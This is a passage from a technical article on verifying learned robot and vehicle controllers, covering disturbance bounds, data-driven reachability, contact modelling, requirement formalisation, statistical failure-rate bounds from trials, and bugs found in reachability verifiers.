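With the surfaces covered, the controllers with a proof did no better than those without one, and LiDAR faults still caused crashes. With the surfaces exposed, one of the proved controllers was safe in none of its ten runs and another in only two, while the other five were each safe in nine. The verifier had to split the starting range into finer pieces for the first two, which suggests they were unusually sensitive to their inputs.

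When Ivanov and colleagues then removed five beams near the corner in simulation, one of the two fragile controllers was safe in only 24% of runs. A better sensor model would therefore have exposed the problem. But they could not train a controller that tolerated the missing beams.

### Estimating the disturbance

The bound on the disturbance w usually comes from data. An engineer records the robot's states, compares each next state with the model's prediction, and uses the largest difference plus a margin as the bound. Narendra and colleagues did this for their seven-joint arm.

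With 95% confidence, the largest of 299 independent recorded differences is an upper bound on at least 99% of future ones. This is too weak for a proof over 50 steps, because up to half of all runs could contain a step that exceeds the bound. To keep that share below 1%, the engineer needs about 15,000 recorded steps. The future differences must also resemble the recorded ones, and they may not if the arm carries a heavier object or moves faster than it did during recording.

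A small error in an assumed bound can invalidate a proof. If the true limit on skill A's disturbance is 0.06 instead of 0.05, the lowest position after five steps falls from 0.92 to 0.89, which is outside skill B's entry set. Assuming a larger bound from the start would be safer, but the proof of the handover would then fail. Software can at least compare predictions with measurements while the robot runs and raise an alarm when a difference exceeds the assumed bound.

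Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, distinguish methods that first fit a model from methods that go directly from data to a proof or controller. They note that the mismatch between a fitted model and the real system is still hard to quantify, particularly for nonlinear systems. They sort the guarantees obtained from data into three kinds, of which the statistical kind relies on random samples, as in the calculation above.

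Lipschitz guarantees cover the gaps between test points by limiting how fast the model error can change, as in the five-point check of an invariant set described earlier. They are hard guarantees only if that limit is known, because estimating it from the same data makes them statistical.

The third kind uses known structure. In skill A, a higher starting position always leads to a higher next position under the same disturbance, so the runs from 2 and 4 under the two extreme disturbances enclose all the others.

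One can also estimate reachable sets without a dynamics model. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model on recorded states and counts a new state as reachable if the network reconstructs it accurately enough. Separate runs set the accuracy threshold. With 80% confidence, the sets miss at most 0.1% of states at every time step. The method handled a simulated chemical reaction with 8,192 state variables, far more than set-based tools can. However, the guarantee requires independent runs from a fixed distribution, and misses can add up to 5% of runs over 50 steps. The sets are also hard to use in a safety proof, because showing that one avoids an unsafe region means checking a neural network's score throughout that region.

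### Contact

Friction makes an object either stick or slip. Suppose a gripper pushes a 1-kilogram block across a table with a force of 4 newtons, and the friction coefficient is between 0.3 and 0.5. The block starts to slide at a force between 2.9 and 4.9 newtons, depending on the coefficient. It may therefore stay still or accelerate at up to 1.06 metres per second squared, and after one second the reachable set extends from 0 to 53 centimetres.

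Each contact point adds cases. In a plane, a point can be open, sticking, or sliding in either direction. A block that touches two fingertips and rests on two corners has up to 4^4 = 256 combinations, although physics excludes many of them. A verifier has to follow every combination that the current set allows. The racing-car proofs had a milder version of this problem because a beam near a corner could hit either of two walls. In those proofs, bounding the network took only about a tenth of the verification time.

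Impacts change velocity almost instantly. If a finger closes at 10 centimetres per second and its position is uncertain by 1 millimetre either way, the moment of contact is uncertain by 20 milliseconds. During that time the enclosure must contain both a moving finger and one that has stopped or rebounded, and if it is a single convex set, it also includes every speed in between. Two fingertip positions a millimetre apart can also lead to very different motions if the finger clears the rim of a cup from one position and catches it from the other. Taylor models and similar methods approximate smooth functions, so they must treat each side of such a jump separately.

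A cruder approach replaces all friction cases with one interval. The friction force on the block lies between −4.9 and 4.9 newtons whether the block sticks or slips, so a tool can treat the force as a disturbance within that range. The resulting enclosure is valid, but it includes motions in which friction pushes a resting block along the table, which real friction cannot do.

Vehicles, drones and pendulums dominate the closed-loop proofs partly because their models contain no changing contacts. The proofs for robot arms described so far cover motion through free space, the energy of a collision, a learned model of a pushed block, or changes in commands. None of them shows that a grasp will hold or a drawer will close.

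### Turning a request into a formula

"Do not spill" must be made precise before a verifier can check it. When a cup accelerates horizontally at a steady rate a, the liquid's surface tilts with slope a/g, where g is gravitational acceleration. If the cup has a radius of 4 cm and is filled to 1 cm below the rim, the liquid reaches the rim when a is a quarter of g, or about 2.5 m/s². A first version of the requirement is therefore "always keep the cup upright and its horizontal acceleration below 2.5 m/s²".

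A robot could satisfy this formula and still spill the liquid. After a sudden start, the liquid can rise about twice as high as under steady acceleration, and repeated jerks in time with its sloshing can push it even higher. Lowering the limit to 1.2 accounts for the sudden start, but accounting for repeated jerks requires a model of the moving liquid, which adds state variables to the proof.

"Handle gently" needs both a lower and an upper limit on grip force. To hold a 60-gram egg between two fingers with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger must press with at least 0.6 newtons. The upper limit is the force that cracks the shell, which has to come from experiments on eggs. For contact with people, the limits on contact energy that Römer and colleagues use are an example of expressing such a requirement in numbers. A mistake in any of these numbers weakens the verification result even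 if every later step is correct.

### Bounds from trials

Trials of the whole robot avoid most of this modelling, because the real camera, friction and network all take part. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, recommend statistical methods for learned systems that are too complex to check exhaustively. The earlier calculation for 300 clean runs of skill A extends to any number n of independent trials without a failure. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then:

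p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 trials, one failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, or nearly six years at one minute per trial.

Recent robot experiments are much smaller. Römer and colleagues tested four combinations of task and policy, with 30 filtered runs each, and recorded no constraint violations. Each set of 30 runs supports an upper bound of about 9.5% on the violation rate. Pooling all 120 runs lowers the bound to 2.5%, but that bound applies only to an equal mixture of the four combinations.

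Independence means that each trial is a fresh draw from the situations the robot will face. Three hundred runs that use each of ten mugs 30 times include only ten independent mugs. If none of the ten causes a failure, up to 26% of new mugs might still cause one. The calibration in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* accounts for this by counting each run as one case, but its guarantee applies only if the camera shift is drawn afresh for each run. A camera that has been knocked out of position stays there until someone corrects it. If that position is one of the rare bad ones, every run until then may be affected.

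The environment must also stay the same. Suppose 300 trials without a failure support a 1% limit on the failure rate, but 5% of later runs involve something absent from the trials, such as a wet floor. If the robot fails in all of those runs, the overall failure rate could be almost 6%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists open-ended variability and shifts away from the training data among the main difficulties for learned policies in use. A software update, a worn gripper or a new camera also requires new trials.

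Repeated testing also weakens the result. A policy that fails 2% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 149 trials in a row. If its developers run 20 such batches and report only a clean one, they have a 64% chance of getting at least one.

This problem arises in Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, which tests a learned drone-racing policy in simulation. The software samples starting states from a ball in the state space and runs the policy from each. If a run fails, it shrinks the ball to exclude that start and draws a new batch, until a batch has no failures. To keep the failure rate below ε with confidence 1 − β, the number of samples must satisfy

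N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d)

where d is the number of quantities fitted to the samples. For ε = 0.01, β = 0.001 and d = 1, N is 1,582. Smith and colleagues apply this guarantee to the last batch and leave the certification of the whole search to future work. It also concerns starts spread evenly over the ball, so a small unsafe pocket matters much more if opponents tend to force the drone into it.

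### Errors in the verifiers

Even with correct assumptions, the program that produced the proof may contain a bug or round a number the wrong way. Competition results have already revealed false proofs from network verifiers. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, looked for similar errors in reachability tools based on Taylor models. They wrote a separate checker that repeats the key test at every time step, which is whether the guessed error interval encloses the error computed from it. The checker runs in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if it can verify every step. An AI model helped write the code, but Lean has verified a proof that the safety property holds whenever the checker gives a positive answer.

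The checker was tested on 17 certificates extracted from three tools on ARCH-COMP competition problems, none of which involved neural networks. It accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach. A rejected certificate does not mean that the computed set is wrong, but the rejections pointed to real errors. For the equation ẋ = x², with starting values between 7/8 and 9/8, Flow* returned an upper bound that a true solution exceeds by about 0.00000013. With a safety limit placed in that gap, Flow* reported "SAFE" although the solution crosses the limit. The solver inside JuliaReach made an error of about 0.000002 on the same equation.

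Errors of this size would hardly matter for a robot that keeps 30 centimetres from a wall. But they show that a tool's answer is not automatically a proof, and other errors could be larger. Verisig, the tool used to verify the racing-car controllers, relies on Flow*.

Checking an accepted certificate took between 16 seconds and 31 minutes, and the largest certificate had 134,888 time steps. This speed requires trusting Lean's compiler. A version for the theorem prover KeYmaera X relies on a smaller trusted core, but took about eight minutes or more to check ten steps of the problems it could handle. Both checkers accept only polynomial differential equations, so they cannot yet check a closed loop that contains a ReLU or tanh network.

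Daggitt and colleagues address a different problem, how to connect the proof about the network to the proof about the rest of the system. Teuber and colleagues had earlier connected the two by hand, so a mismatch in units or in the order of inputs could go unnoticed. An engineer using the language Vehicle writes the network's required property once, and the software translates it into queries for a network verifier and into a statement for any of four proof assistants (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra).

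They proved the crosswind theorem in all four, with no limit on how long the car drives. In Rocq, they also proved a guarantee without a time limit for a medical device that has a neural controller and is modeled by a differential equation. These proofs still assume that the network verifier's answer is correct, so a bug in that verifier could make the final theorem false for the actual network.
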